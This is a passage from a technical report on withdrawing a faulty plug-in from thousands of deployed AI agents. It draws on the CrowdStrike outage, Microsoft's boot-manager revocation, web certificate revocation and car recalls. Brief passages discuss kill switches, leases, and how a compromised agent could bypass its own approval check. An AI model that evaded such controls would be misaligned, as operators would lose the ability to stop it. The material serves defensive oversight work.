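A disabling order may add a plug-in to a blocklist, which names the components an endpoint must refuse. Certificate revocation lists on the web work this way. An endpoint with an outdated blocklist keeps running the plug-in, and even a current blocklist can miss a copy that someone has renamed or repackaged.

An allowlist names the components an endpoint may run, so it blocks everything else, including copies that nobody thought to list. But removing a plug-in from the central allowlist doesn't block it on an endpoint that isn't responding, because that endpoint still has the old list.

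A minimum-version rule blocks every version below a given number. The operator doesn't have to identify all the faulty versions, and an attacker can't bypass the repair by reinstalling an old one. An endpoint that doesn't respond keeps the old minimum.

An expiry date on a list or an approval would help only if something checks the date. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, by the security company ESET, describes 11 old boot loaders (the small programs that start an operating system) that attackers could use to run their own code at startup. The loaders depended on a Microsoft certificate from 2011, and ESET warned that the certificate's expiry makes no difference to the check at startup (The Hacker News, 2026). They remained usable until Microsoft explicitly revoked them on 9 June 2026, about four months after ESET reported the problem.

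A remote feature switch turns off one function and leaves the rest of the agent working. AWS's agent guidance, *AGENTREL06-BP05 Implement dynamic capability toggling*, recommends placing the switch at the gateway and giving the agent a fallback, such as keyword search when a more advanced search is off. For finer control, the agent can poll a configuration service and store the settings locally. An agent that loses contact may then keep the function on, because the last setting it received was "on". TechTarget recommends that an agent lock or limit itself when it loses contact with the system that controls it. A maximum age for the stored settings would have that effect.

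The operator can also have its servers refuse an old copy when it next connects. This works even if the endpoint never received the disabling order, so it is the most dependable method for endpoints that reconnect late. The server should check the credential rather than the version number the agent reports, since a tampered copy can report any number. Until the endpoint connects, the plug-in can still delete files on the local disk.

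### Staged rollout as an algorithm

In a staged rollout, the operator sends a change to a small group of endpoints first and then to larger ones. For the company's 10,000 installations, the procedure could run as follows:

1. Divide the endpoints into groups of 100, 1,000 and 8,900, with every type of device in the first group.
2. Record how many endpoints normally crash, report errors or fall silent, and set limits for each.
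3. Send the order to the first group and wait for a fixed time.
4. If any measure exceeds its limit, halt and reverse the order. Otherwise, send it to the next group and repeat the check.

The first group has to be varied as well as large enough. If an order breaks 3% of endpoints at random, the probability that a group of 100 includes at least one broken endpoint is 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. If it breaks one endpoint in 1,000, the probability is under 10%. Faults often affect a particular type of device, so choosing devices by type can find problems that a random group of the same size would miss. Microsoft advises organisations to test at least one device of each type before a change to Windows startup, because Microsoft can't test every combination of hardware and firmware.

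Missing replies have to count as a health signal too, because an endpoint crashed by the order can't report the crash. About 6% of the company's endpoints are silent anyway, so six missing replies from the first 100 would be normal, but 20 would be a reason to halt the rollout. A disabling order also needs separate measurements of the plug-in's calls, which should fall to zero, and the agent's other work, which should continue.

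### When to skip the stages

Staging protects endpoints against a bad order, but endpoints waiting for a disabling order keep running the faulty component. If the company waits four hours after each of the first two groups, the 1,000 endpoints in the second group run the plug-in for four extra hours and the 8,900 in the last group for eight. An immediate order to everyone would have avoided those 75,200 endpoint-hours of exposure. Half-hour waits reduce the figure to 9,400.

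The company can compare this exposure with the damage that staging prevents. Staging is worthwhile if

*q* × *L* × *B* > *h* × *E*

where *q* is the chance that the order itself is faulty, *L* is the cost of an endpoint that the order breaks, *B* is the number of endpoints outside the first group, *h* is the harm a running plug-in does per hour, and *E* is the extra exposure in endpoint-hours. With a 1% chance of a faulty order and a cost of $500 per broken endpoint, the left side is 0.01 × 500 × 9,900 = $49,500. Four-hour waits are then worthwhile only if the plug-in does less than about 66 cents of harm per endpoint per hour. With half-hour waits, the limit rises to about $5.27.

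The comparison favors staging because it assumes that a faulty order breaks every endpoint and that the first group always reveals the fault. Shorter waits make the second assumption less likely to hold. Still, the comparison shows that the company can often shorten the stages when it can't wait through long ones.

Skipping the rollout stages is easiest to justify when an attacker is already using the component, or when its effects are severe and permanent. Even then, the operator should be able to reverse the order quickly and should have used the same mechanism before on the same types of endpoint. TechTarget recommends regular shutdown drills on agents in production, which would provide that experience. An order that affects anything an endpoint needs to start, or to receive the next order, should go to a small group first, if only for ten minutes.

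The company can also refuse the plug-in's requests at the billing service for all 10,000 endpoints at once, because that takes seconds to undo, and remove the plug-in from their disks in stages. The groups may need a different sequence from ordinary updates, which often start with the least important machines. After a brief trial, the endpoints where the plug-in can do the most damage should come first.

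### CrowdStrike's faulty update of July 2024

The security company CrowdStrike staged only some changes to its Falcon sensor, a program that runs on customers' machines. According to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new sensor code went first to the company's own machines and then to early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not stage "Rapid Response Content", the settings that define which behaviour the sensor looks for, because it was meant to respond to new threats quickly.

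CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure to a mismatch in sensor version 7.11. A new template for detection rules defined 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The tests and the first four releases of content for this template used a wildcard, which matches anything, for the last input, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value. On 19 July, a new rule required the sensor to check that value. The sensor read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. The program that checked content before release had passed the rule because it was also designed for 21 inputs.

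CrowdStrike had relied partly on the success of earlier releases, which was weak evidence because none of them had used the part that failed. The same could happen to a company that has disabled dozens of plug-ins without trouble and then disables the first one that another component depends on.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. Only machines that were online during those 78 minutes could receive it, so endpoints that were offline and silent throughout escaped. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to a random 1% of the affected machines and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed.

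Working machines downloaded the corrected file automatically. Many crashed machines could not, because the sensor's driver loads early in startup and could crash Windows again before the download finished. Stanford University IT's *CrowdStrike Outage Affecting Windows Computers Worldwide* advised users to restart as many as 15 to 20 times, hoping that Windows would stay up long enough to get the file. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) recommended a wired connection, which connects sooner than Wi-Fi.

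If that failed, someone had to repair the machine in person. Microsoft supplied a tool that ran from a USB drive, but on disks encrypted with its BitLocker software, the user might first have to enter a recovery key. On 23 July, CrowdStrike also added the faulty file to its central list of known-bad files, which was in effect a disabling order. This could rescue some machines still stuck in the loop if their network connection was strong enough for the order to arrive in the short time between startup and the next crash.

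CrowdStrike measured recovery by comparing the number of Windows sensors online with the number before the update. The count was over 97% of the earlier number on 24 July and about 99% on 29 July. It usually varied by about 1% from week to week, so by 29 July it was roughly back to normal. This doesn't establish that 99% of the crashed machines were working, because the count included sensors that had never crashed. If half of all sensors had crashed, a shortfall of 1% of the total would be 2% of the crashed ones. A newly installed machine could also offset one that was still broken.

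After the July 2024 outage, CrowdStrike began releasing new rules in stages. Each rule now goes to a test group and then to successively wider "rings", and the company waits at each ring to study the effect on endpoints. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president, told a congressional subcommittee that the company can reverse a change before it reaches more machines, SecurityWeek reports. CrowdStrike was still releasing 10 to 12 updates a day, according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike exec apologizes to Congress for July outage* (2024).

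Customers can now also choose to receive content early or late, according to The Record's *CrowdStrike tells Congress of two process changes to address July outage incident* (2024). CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that they can pin a machine to one version of the content, and that sensors now detect a crash loop and enter a safe mode on their own. This self-recovery helps with machines that a remote fix can't reach. If an operator offers pinning for AI agents, a pinned endpoint might respond to every message and still not apply an urgent disabling order. The operator would have to decide in advance which orders can override a customer's choice.

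### Microsoft's revocation of old Windows boot software

To fix a flaw known as CVE-2023-24932, Microsoft had to revoke old versions of the Windows boot manager, which loads the operating system, on every machine. A malicious program called BlackLotus had exploited the boot manager to bypass Secure Boot, a firmware check that allows only trusted software to start the computer. Repairing the boot manager was not enough, because an attacker could put back an older version that the firmware still trusted.

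Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023) announced a rollout in three phases to limit the disruption. The plan has since grown, as Microsoft's *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023) and Microsoft's *Latest Windows hardening guidance and key dates* (2023) record:

| Start | What Microsoft did |
|---|---|
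| 9 May 2023 | Released the fix switched off, with manual steps for applying the revocations |
| 11 July 2023 | Simplified the steps and added log entries showing whether a revocation had succeeded |
| 9 April 2024 | Asked organisations to test a new method, which revokes the certificate behind all the old boot managers |
| 9 July 2024 | Asked customers to begin deployment, and added a minimum-version rule |
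| Not announced | Updates will revoke the certificate automatically on capable devices, and users won't be able to opt out |

In April 2024, Microsoft switched from trying to list every vulnerable boot manager to revoking the certificate, because this was more reliable. But revocation also blocks old boot managers that people still need.

On each device, the administrator must first add a new certificate from 2023 to the firmware's allowlist, then install a boot manager signed with it, and only then add the old certificate to the blocklist. The final step stores a minimum version number in the firmware, after which any boot manager with a lower number will not run. Microsoft has interlocked the steps because a machine would not start if its old certificate were blocked before it had a new boot manager. Administrators can confirm the revocation by reading the firmware's blocklist directly.

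Much of the delay comes from things that never appear in an inventory of running computers, such as recovery drives and installation disks, which stop working on an updated machine if they were made before the change. Some organisations also start computers over the network from a shared server. Microsoft explains that they can't update the server's boot files until every machine the server supports has the new certificate. A single machine that hasn't confirmed it has the certificate can therefore hold up the whole group, or lose its ability to start from the network if the organisation goes ahead.

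Firmware caused further problems. Microsoft blocked the changes on Arm-based devices with Qualcomm firmware and on certain older Windows servers. It also blocked them on HP machines with one security feature until their owners update the firmware. Some VMware virtual machines failed to start after the changes, and other devices asked for a BitLocker recovery key.

The revocation can't be reversed while the device uses Secure Boot, and reformatting the disk doesn't remove it. If a machine won't start, the recovery procedure is to turn Secure Boot off and restore the factory keys, which leaves the machine open to the original attack until someone completes the repair.

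Microsoft first listed mandatory enforcement for "October 2024 or later", and then for January 2026 at the earliest, with at least six months' warning. When Microsoft revised its guidance in June 2026, over three years after the first fix, it still had not announced a date. Jason Sandys of Microsoft (2026) wrote in March that the company recommends revoking the certificate "in the long run".

The certificate is scheduled to expire on 19 October 2026, according to Microsoft's *Preparing the Windows ecosystem for next-generation code signing*, but its expiry is not a substitute for revoking it. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), a device without the new certificates still starts and installs ordinary updates after the old ones expire, but it can no longer receive new revocation lists for the startup process. Such a device appears to work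 normally and answers messages, but it can't receive the next disabling order of this kind. Microsoft was still distributing the new certificates in phases in November 2026, according to @IT's *Outlookのゼロデイ修正に注意。右クリックメニュー刷新や「クラウド再構築」など新機能を盛り込んだWindows 11「KB5132061」詳細* (2026).

Caution made sense at first because an attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to exploit the flaw, while a bad revocation can leave a machine unable to start. But an optional fix protects only the owners who apply it, and after three years, many of those who haven't probably never will. A company that rolls out a disabling order in stages should set a date for the last stage at the outset, and should have to give a reason for moving it.

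### When the company can call the rollout finished

A workable rule specifies what has to be true of every endpoint, including those that never reply. The company may never finish if it waits for all 10,000 acknowledgements, and stopping at some percentage may leave out the machines that matter most.

The company starts by making a fixed list of the endpoints that had the plug-in when it decided to act. Without a fixed list, new installations raise the percentage and retired ones distort it, as could happen with CrowdStrike's count. The company also has to remove the plug-in from installation images and backups, or endpoints later created from them may contain it.

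The company then sets a deadline, such as 72 hours for an order sent on a Friday, so that office machines have time to come back online. After the deadline, it stops waiting for the endpoints that haven't confirmed and deals with them another way.

Meanwhile, staff can draw a random sample of 60 from the 600 silent endpoints and check each one by phoning its user or going to look. If the plug-in has stopped on all 60, the company can be 95% confident that it is still running on no more than 27 of the 600. If staff can't find 12 of the 60, they should count them as possibly running. That suggests the plug-in could be running on up to about 120 of the 600, before allowing for sampling error. Leaving out the missing machines would bias the result, because a machine that nobody can find is probably not well managed.

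The 9,400 endpoints that acknowledged the order also need to be sampled. If staff check 300 of them at random and find no running plug-in, they can conclude at the same level of confidence that at most about 1% of the group, or about 94 endpoints, are still running it. That is more than the 27 that could remain in the silent group after a clean sample. Reading the plug-in's actual state from every endpoint that answers, as administrators can do with the Windows blocklist, would remove most of this doubt.

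Suppose that by the deadline 380 of the 600 have returned and disabled the plug-in, and 70 turn out to be retired machines or duplicate entries. The other 150 have not responded. If the plug-in issues refunds, the company sets the billing service to refuse the plug-in's requests from those endpoints and tests that the refusal works. It can then close the rollout for refunds, even if the plug-in is still running on some of the 150.

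It also leaves a standing order, with no end date, for endpoints that reconnect late. When any of the 150 reconnects, it first receives the current list of disabled components, and it gets new credentials only after showing that the faulty plug-in is off. An endpoint that fails this check goes into isolation, and someone investigates.

If the plug-in deletes local files, neither the block at the billing service nor the standing order protects a machine running offline. The company can send people to find the 150 machines, starting with those that hold data it can't replace, or a named manager can accept the remaining risk. The company should then report 150 endpoints in an unknown state, rather than a rollout that is 98.5% complete.

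## Measurements of certificate revocation on the web

The company in the running example can list the 150 endpoints whose state it doesn't know. Organisations that withdraw websites' credentials have no such list, because the browsers that have to refuse those credentials never report back.

A web certificate is a file that a website presents to prove its identity and set up an encrypted connection. It ties the site's name to a public key, and the site keeps the matching private key secret. A certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust, signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the name. Anyone who steals the private key can impersonate the site until the certificate expires.

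A certificate authority can revoke a stolen certificate before it expires, but the thief's copy doesn't change. Revocation protects people only if their browsers learn of it, and the authority has no list of the billions of browsers in use and gets no acknowledgements from them. There are also many certificates to track. Schanck (2025), in *Clubcards for the WebPKI*, counted 903 million live certificates and 8.7 million revoked ones on one day in October 2024.

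### Lists, status checks and stapled proofs

The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file in which an authority publishes the serial numbers of its revoked certificates. Each list includes the date of the next one, and a browser may rely on its copy until then. APNIC's *Revocation of X.509 certificates* (2026) reproduces a list from Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, that was valid from 22 April to 1 May 2026. A browser that downloaded it on the first day could miss a new revocation for nine days.

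Lists can also be large. Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, found that the median certificate pointed to a list of 51 kB and that the largest list was 76 MB. A browser would have to download the list before showing the page. Sometimes the list is unavailable. *PKI Safety Net (PKISN)* (2016) cites a three-month measurement in which only 86.1% of the addresses for fetching lists were available.

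The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query about one certificate. The authority's server returns a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown", and the browser has to wait for it. In *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012), a post on the blog ImperialViolet, Adam Langley of Google reported a median wait of about 300 milliseconds and an average of nearly a second. According to Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, a blocked check can stall the page for up to 15 seconds. Each check also shows the authority which site someone is visiting. Browsers can reuse an answer for days, so it may be out of date.

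With OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer itself and sends it with the certificate. This removes the delay and the privacy problem, but a thief running a fake site can leave the answer out, or send one that was signed before the revocation and hasn't expired. If a certificate is marked "must-staple", browsers refuse it without a current answer. The site then goes down if the authority's servers stop supplying answers. *Revocation Statuses on the Internet* (2021) cites an earlier study's conclusion that those servers were too unreliable for must-staple.

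### Why browsers fail open

When a check gets no answer, the browser has to accept or refuse the certificate. Browser developers call these choices soft-fail and hard-fail, which correspond to fail-open and fail-closed. Most browsers chose to fail open.

In a series of posts that began with *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), Langley defended browsers' decision not to fail closed, but argued that a check that fails open is useless. *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) gives the reasons for not failing closed. Networks lose requests, so users would see random errors. Hotel Wi-Fi often makes guests log in on a page that needs a certificate, while blocking the server that could confirm the certificate is still valid. And if every browser failed closed, an attacker could take down many websites at once by overwhelming one authority's status server.

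The second claim holds because a thief has to intercept the victim's traffic to the site to use a stolen key, for example by running a fake Wi-Fi access point. Someone in that position can usually also block the status check, which Langley compared to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash", and a fail-open browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

Some attackers can intercept traffic to the site but not to the authority, for instance by hijacking the site's domain name. Langley argues that these attackers can staple an old proof. They can also get a new certificate, because authorities test whether an applicant controls the site, and the attacker controls it at that moment. If the owner has that certificate revoked, the attacker can go to another authority.

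Chrome therefore stopped making most online checks, and Google now sends it a list of selected revocations through the browser's update mechanism. An attacker can defeat an online check by blocking it only during the attack, but defeating the list requires blocking updates continuously from the time of the revocation.

GRC, which had set up a test site with a revoked certificate, objected in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* that many attackers aren't in a position to block a revocation check, so even a check that fails open stops them. GRC had also used Firefox's fail-closed option without any problems. That is weak evidence, because attackers have no reason to target the status servers when few people turn the option on.

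GRC also argued that a browser might have stored a revocation list before the attack began. In *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley replied that browsers prefer OCSP and so rarely download lists. Windows downloaded one only after storing 50 OCSP answers for one authority's certificate. Authorities also split their lists, so the part Windows downloaded might not cover the site in question.

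Liu, Tome and colleagues prefer browsers to fail closed. They point out that certificate authorities can spread copies of their answers over many servers, which makes an attack harder, and that visible failures would put pressure on authorities with unreliable services. Robin Alden of the certificate authority Comodo complained in a 2015 industry discussion that critics such as Langley treated imperfect revocation as worthless. Brian Smith, another critic, called Alden's description a "terrible mischaracterization" in *Short-Lived Certificate Ballot* (2015).

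Alden's complaint is partly right when the attack and the status check travel by different routes. Langley accepts this for signed software. Someone who can email a malicious program to a victim usually can't interfere with the victim's network, so even a fail-open check is useful. Langley's case is stronger for websites. If browsers blocked a site whenever its check went unanswered, and one check in a hundred did, a person who opened 50 sites a day would find a legitimate site blocked about every other day and might well switch browsers.

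### Who revoked and who checked

Liu, Tome and colleagues set out to measure how many revocations browsers were missing. Between October 2013 and March 2015, 74 scans looked for certificates at every address in IPv4, the older and more common internet address system. The researchers used the 5.07 million certificates from these scans that traced back to a trusted authority. They also downloaded 2,800 revocation lists every day for six months.

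Before April 2014, authorities had revoked just over 1% of unexpired certificates. That month, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that could expose private keys. By the end of the measurements, the revoked share was over 8%. But according to an earlier study that Liu, Tome and colleagues cite, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked a certificate had done so after a month.

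Over 0.6% of the certificates that websites were still using had been revoked. The sites' administrators had apparently asked for the revocation but failed to install the replacement on every machine. Another 4,384 certificates contained no address for a revocation list or a status server, so a browser had nowhere to check whether they had been revoked.

Liu, Tome and colleagues created their own certificate authority and ran 244 test configurations on 30 combinations of browser and operating system. They varied the type of certificate, the method of checking and whether the status server responded. No browser made all the necessary checks with its default settings, and no mobile browser made any. Two Android browsers requested a stapled proof and then connected even when the proof showed that the certificate was revoked. When the status of a site's own certificate was unavailable, only Internet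 Explorer 11 rejected the certificate outright.

Google limited Chrome's revocation list to 250 kB, and the list covered 41,105 of 11.5 million revoked certificates, or less than 0.4%. Of the revocations that Google added, 60% appeared on the list within a day and over 90% within two days. Google also removed some of them before the certificates expired, typically about six months before.

These browser tests are over ten years old, and Google has since changed what it puts on the list. In 2024 it added certificates that authorities had revoked because of a compromised key, and said that Chrome should block them within 24 to 48 hours. On 16 October 2024, Schanck found 28,575 such revocations on the web and 28,669 entries of all kinds in Chrome's list. A list with about 1% of all revocations might therefore include most of the dangerous ones, if authorities label them correctly. Mozilla's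 *CRLite* casts doubt on the labels, because about half of all revocations have no stated reason and some owners may prefer not to mention a security problem.

### Sending every revocation to every browser

In 2014 Langley considered adding every revocation to Chrome's list. A quick search turned up 4.2 million, which would take 39 MB. Langley expected the total to reach about 300 MB within five years, which seemed too much to send to phones.

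Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017) showed in *CRLite* how to send far less data. Their system uses Bloom filters, compact tables that match every item in a set but also match some items outside it by mistake. A single filter of revoked certificates would block some valid websites. Public logs list almost all web certificates, so the server that builds the filters can test them against those certificates in advance and correct the mistakes.

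The server builds a filter from the revoked certificates. It runs all the valid certificates through this filter and builds a second filter from those that match by mistake. The second filter may wrongly match some revoked certificates, so the server puts those in a third, and continues until there are no mistakes left. A browser runs a certificate through the filters in order until one doesn't match. The browser gets the right answer for every certificate the server knew about, without contacting anyone.

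Larisch and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a browser using CRLite, a system that sends browsers the web's certificate revocations, would need to download 10 MB at the start and then 580 kB a day. By mid-2024 the web had grown, and Schanck put the figures at 18 MB and 800 kB. Mozilla had built CRLite into Firefox but never turned it on for everyone, partly because of the size of the downloads.

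Schanck's replacement, the clubcard, needs only two levels. The first is again a filter that makes some mistakes. The second stores one bit for each certificate that matches the first, showing whether that certificate is actually revoked.

For example, if 10,000 of a million certificates are revoked, a first filter that wrongly matches one valid certificate in 64 will match the 10,000 revoked ones and about 15,500 valid ones. It needs six bits for each revoked certificate, or 60,000 bits. The second level needs one bit for each of the 25,500 matches. Together they take about 85,500 bits, or 10.7 kB. Schanck simulated this case and got an average of 11.1 kB, including overhead. A plain list would take about 380 kB, at the 38 bytes per entry that Liu, Tome and colleagues measured.

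If revocations are random, the smallest possible size for *n* certificates with *r* revoked is about

*n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

In the example this minimum is 10.1 kB, and the clubcard is close to it. But real revocations aren't random. Some authorities revoke a much larger share of their certificates than others, so Schanck encodes each authority's certificates separately. If two authorities had each issued half of the million certificates, and one had revoked 1.9% and the other 0.1%, the minimum would fall to 9.2 kB. On the web's actual certificates, encoding by authority produced a file of 7.0 MB. Such files were on average 54% smaller than the older design's.

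Between full files, browsers download small updates. Schanck calculated how much data each user would need at different intervals:

| Time between updates | Time between full files | Average download per day |
|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 20 days | 493 kB |
| 12 hours | 45 days | 279 kB |
| 24 hours | 90 days | 193 kB |
| 48 hours | 180 days | 150 kB |

Firefox's current setup is close to the one in the second row of the table. Mozilla turned the system on for all desktop users in version 137, in 2025. Their browsers download an update every 12 hours and a full file of about 4 MB every 45 days, for a combined average of 300 kB a day. According to Mozilla, Chrome's partial list takes about 600 kB.

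Even this list settled only 93% of checks in Firefox Nightly, a test version of the browser. Another 5% involved certificates that the downloaded data didn't cover, probably new ones and those from private authorities, and 2% came from users who hadn't downloaded the data. The software returns a separate result for certificates outside its coverage, so it doesn't treat missing information as a sign that a certificate is valid. Zhu and Wang's "indeterminate" verdict serves the same purpose for agents.

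A mass revocation could make the file much larger. Schanck considers an authority with 180 million certificates that normally adds 0.29 MB to the file. If it revoked a random half of them, it would add 25.4 MB. But if it revoked every certificate from one bad week, and the file grouped certificates by expiry date as well as by authority, it would add only 0.27 MB, because a fully revoked group takes almost no space to describe. Similarly, one entry is enough to disable every copy of a software version, but scattered copies need an entry each.

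### Letting certificates run out

In *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* (1998), Ronald Rivest of MIT proposes doing without revocation lists. He begins with the question of who bears the risk. An electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may require proof of employment that is at most a day old, which a weekly revocation list can't provide. Rivest concludes that whoever accepts a credential should decide how recent the evidence must be, and the person presenting it should fetch that evidence. The simplest evidence is a newly issued certificate, which an employee who has just lost the job can't get.

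Rivest also suggested giving each certificate two end dates. The issuer guarantees the certificate until the first date. Between the two dates it is probably still good, which is enough for a minor transaction, but a careful acceptor can insist on a newer one. After the second date nobody should accept it. Separate bureaus would collect reports of stolen keys and issue "certificates of health" for keys that had not been reported.

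Langley similarly argued in 2011, in a passage that APNIC quotes, that certificates should last only a few days and that an authority that wants to revoke one should "just stop renewing it". This is effectively a lease. Websites, which have administrators, would have to contact the authority instead of billions of browsers doing so, and a browser would need only a clock. Nobody would notice if an authority's servers went down for six hours, because existing certificates would still be valid.

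The web has been moving from OCSP to revocation lists. The CA/Browser Forum, the industry body that sets the rules for certificates, made OCSP optional and revocation lists mandatory, according to heise online's *Schedule published*. Let's Encrypt shut down its OCSP service on 6 August 2025. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason and the resources needed to run the service as another. At its peak, the service handled over 140,000 requests a second.

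In January 2026 Let's Encrypt made certificates that last 160 hours, just over six days, available to everyone. They are optional for domain names, and McPherrin (2026) says in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that there is no plan to make them the default, because not every site has automated its renewals. Certificates for IP addresses must be this short-lived, because IP addresses change hands more often than domain names.

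Lifetimes for other certificates are falling more slowly. The dates come from Help Net Security's *IT bosses are confident they've found the certificates they don't know about* (2026), Let's Encrypt's *64-Day Certificate Lifetimes Coming Feb 2027* (2026) and Let's Encrypt's *Decreasing Certificate Lifetimes to 45 Days*:

| Date | Industry maximum | Let's Encrypt default |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 90 days |
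| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 90 days |
| 10 February 2027 | 200 days | 64 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 64 days |
| 16 February 2028 | 100 days | 45 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 45 days |

In December 2026, a new certificate can still last 200 days. The limits apply only to new certificates, so some with the old 398-day term will remain valid until April 2027.

APNIC doubts that shorter certificate lifetimes help much, because attackers now complete a break-in within minutes, which makes a 45-day certificate hardly safer than a 90-day one. That is true of an attack that is over in an hour, but a shorter lifetime does stop a thief from using a stolen key for months. Short lifetimes mostly protect people whose software doesn't check revocations properly. Firefox, for example, normally learns of a revocation within about half a day, long before a six-day certificate would expire.

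Shorter lifetimes leave less time to fix a failed renewal. Let's Encrypt recommends renewing after about two thirds of the lifetime, according to Help Net Security's *Let's Encrypt TLS certificate lifetimes to drop from 90 to 64 days* (2026). This leaves 30 days before expiry for a 90-day certificate, 15 days for a 45-day one and about 53 hours for a six-day one. If a site renews every 60 days, a 45-day certificate would expire before the site tried to replace it.

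Many organisations aren't ready. The certificate authority Sectigo commissioned a survey of 500 senior IT and security leaders in July 2026. Only 4% automated more than 90% of their certificate renewals, and 61% reported a certificate-related outage or incident in the previous year. Sectigo has a commercial interest in the subject, but the respondents had little reason to exaggerate their own failures.

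### From browsers to agents

Someone who steals a website's private key doesn't gain control of visitors' browsers, so those browsers can still reject the site's certificate once it is revoked or expires. But an agent may be the only software on its machine that checks whether a plug-in is still approved, in which case an attacker who controls the agent can bypass the check. As with leases, the billing service can check approval before it issues a refund, but the check on deleting local files has to be in the operating system or another program that the agent can't change.

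If the agent is sound and only the plug-in is malicious, the case is closer to Langley's example of signed software. The plug-in's author probably doesn't control the company's network, so a check before the plug-in loads would block it on most connected endpoints, even if the check fails open.

Two of the main obstacles to revocation on the web, list size and privacy, hardly affect a company. At 38 bytes an entry, a list of 10,000 disabled components takes 380 kB, so every endpoint can have the complete list without special compression. Online checks don't expose anyone's browsing to an outsider, since the company is checking its own agents. If its 10,000 agents each make two calls a minute and every call requires a check, the server has to answer about 333 requests a second, a tiny fraction of what Let's Encrypt handled.

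The web's time limits are much too long for agents. An agent that makes two calls a minute makes 1,440 in the 12 hours between Firefox updates, and 19,200 before a six-day certificate expires. The company would need permissions that last minutes or hours. An agent with a one-hour permission that followed the two-thirds rule would renew it after 40 minutes, so it could keep working through a 20-minute failure of the issuer.

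Under Rivest's rule, the company would not have to choose one lifetime for all permissions. The billing service could accept an hour-old permission for a $20 refund but require one issued within the last minute for a $5,000 refund. A healthy agent that lost its connection to the issuer could then keep paying small refunds for up to an hour, while a disabled agent could keep paying large ones for no more than a minute.

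## Completion rates in product recalls and remote clean-ups

Certificate authorities never learn how many browsers refused a revoked certificate. Car makers know more, because US rules require them to tell the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how many recalled vehicles they have repaired. They report every quarter for two years, then once a year for three more. These reports show how complete a withdrawal is when someone has to bring in every unit.

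### Cars that never reach the workshop

A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle must notify the owner by first-class mail and repair the fault for free, but federal law doesn't require the owner to respond. NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) reports an average completion rate of 65.8%, weighted by the number of vehicles, for recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The agency considers a recall mature after five quarterly reports, so roughly a third of the vehicles were still unrepaired more than a year after repairs began.

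Recall completion rates fall steeply as vehicles age. NHTSA's *Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) groups the recalls of 2018 to 2022 by the age of the oldest vehicle in each. Makers had repaired 84.1% of vehicles in recalls where the oldest was up to three years old, 62.6% where it was four to nine, and 34.2% where it was ten or more. The last group also includes newer vehicles, because makers don't break down their figures by model year, so the rate for vehicles at least ten years old is probably below 34.2%.

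Some owners never hear of the recall. According to NHTSA, up to 30% of the unrepaired vehicles in older campaigns change owner or address each year. One maker found that about 45% of owners with open recalls might not be receiving its notices. Canvassers who went door to door in a pilot study found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. Other owners get the letter but don't act on it, and in a 2018 survey 40% gave inconvenience as their main reason. The maker gets no response in either case, but correcting addresses helps only with owners who never received the notice.

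### The Takata airbags

Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbag inflators that can explode and throw metal fragments at the people in the car. The inflators have killed 28 people in the United States, according to the trade newsletter Dealership Guy. The recall grew to 67 million airbags in vehicles from 19 manufacturers.

In September 2017, 25 million of the 43 million airbag inflators recalled by then still needed replacing (Claims Journal, 2017), so makers had dealt with about 42%. By January 2020 they had repaired 36 million airbags, or about 69%, and 15.9 million remained (Axios, 2020). Four years later *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, put completion at almost 80%. The completion rate had risen 27 points in 28 months, then about 11 points in four years. It slowed partly because more airbags were added to the recall and partly because the remaining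 cars were harder to find.

More recently, CARFAX, a company that sells vehicle histories, counted 5.7 million vehicles with defective Takata airbags in April 2025, Carrier Management (2025) reports. That was nearly 750,000 fewer than a year before, a fall of under 12%. A later CARFAX count, which Dealership Guy cites, still exceeds 4.8 million. A falling count doesn't measure repairs alone, because the number of unrepaired inflators also drops when vehicles are scrapped, stolen, exported or judged unreachable, according to an update from the recall's independent monitor that NHTSA published.

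Stronger messages persuaded more of the remaining owners to get repairs. Among 2006 Ford Rangers with a "do not drive" warning, the repair rate rose from 6% in January 2018 to 82% in October, according to NHTSA. But NHTSA's *Consumer Alert* reports that someone later died in a crash in a 2006 Ranger already under the warning. When a Virginia toll-road operator emailed its account holders, the completion rate was eight to ten times higher than with other kinds of outreach, probably because the operator had current addresses and its customers recognised the sender.

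Australia went further and temporarily banned unrepaired vehicles from registration. NHTSA credits the ban with a completion rate of 99.9%. Registration works much like a lease, since an owner who ignores every letter eventually loses permission to drive the car without anyone having to find them. NHTSA objects to copying the ban because it would fall hardest on poorer households, which more often own old cars and have no other transport. An operator whose agents stop by default faces the same objection from users who can't easily renew.

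### Repairs sent over the air

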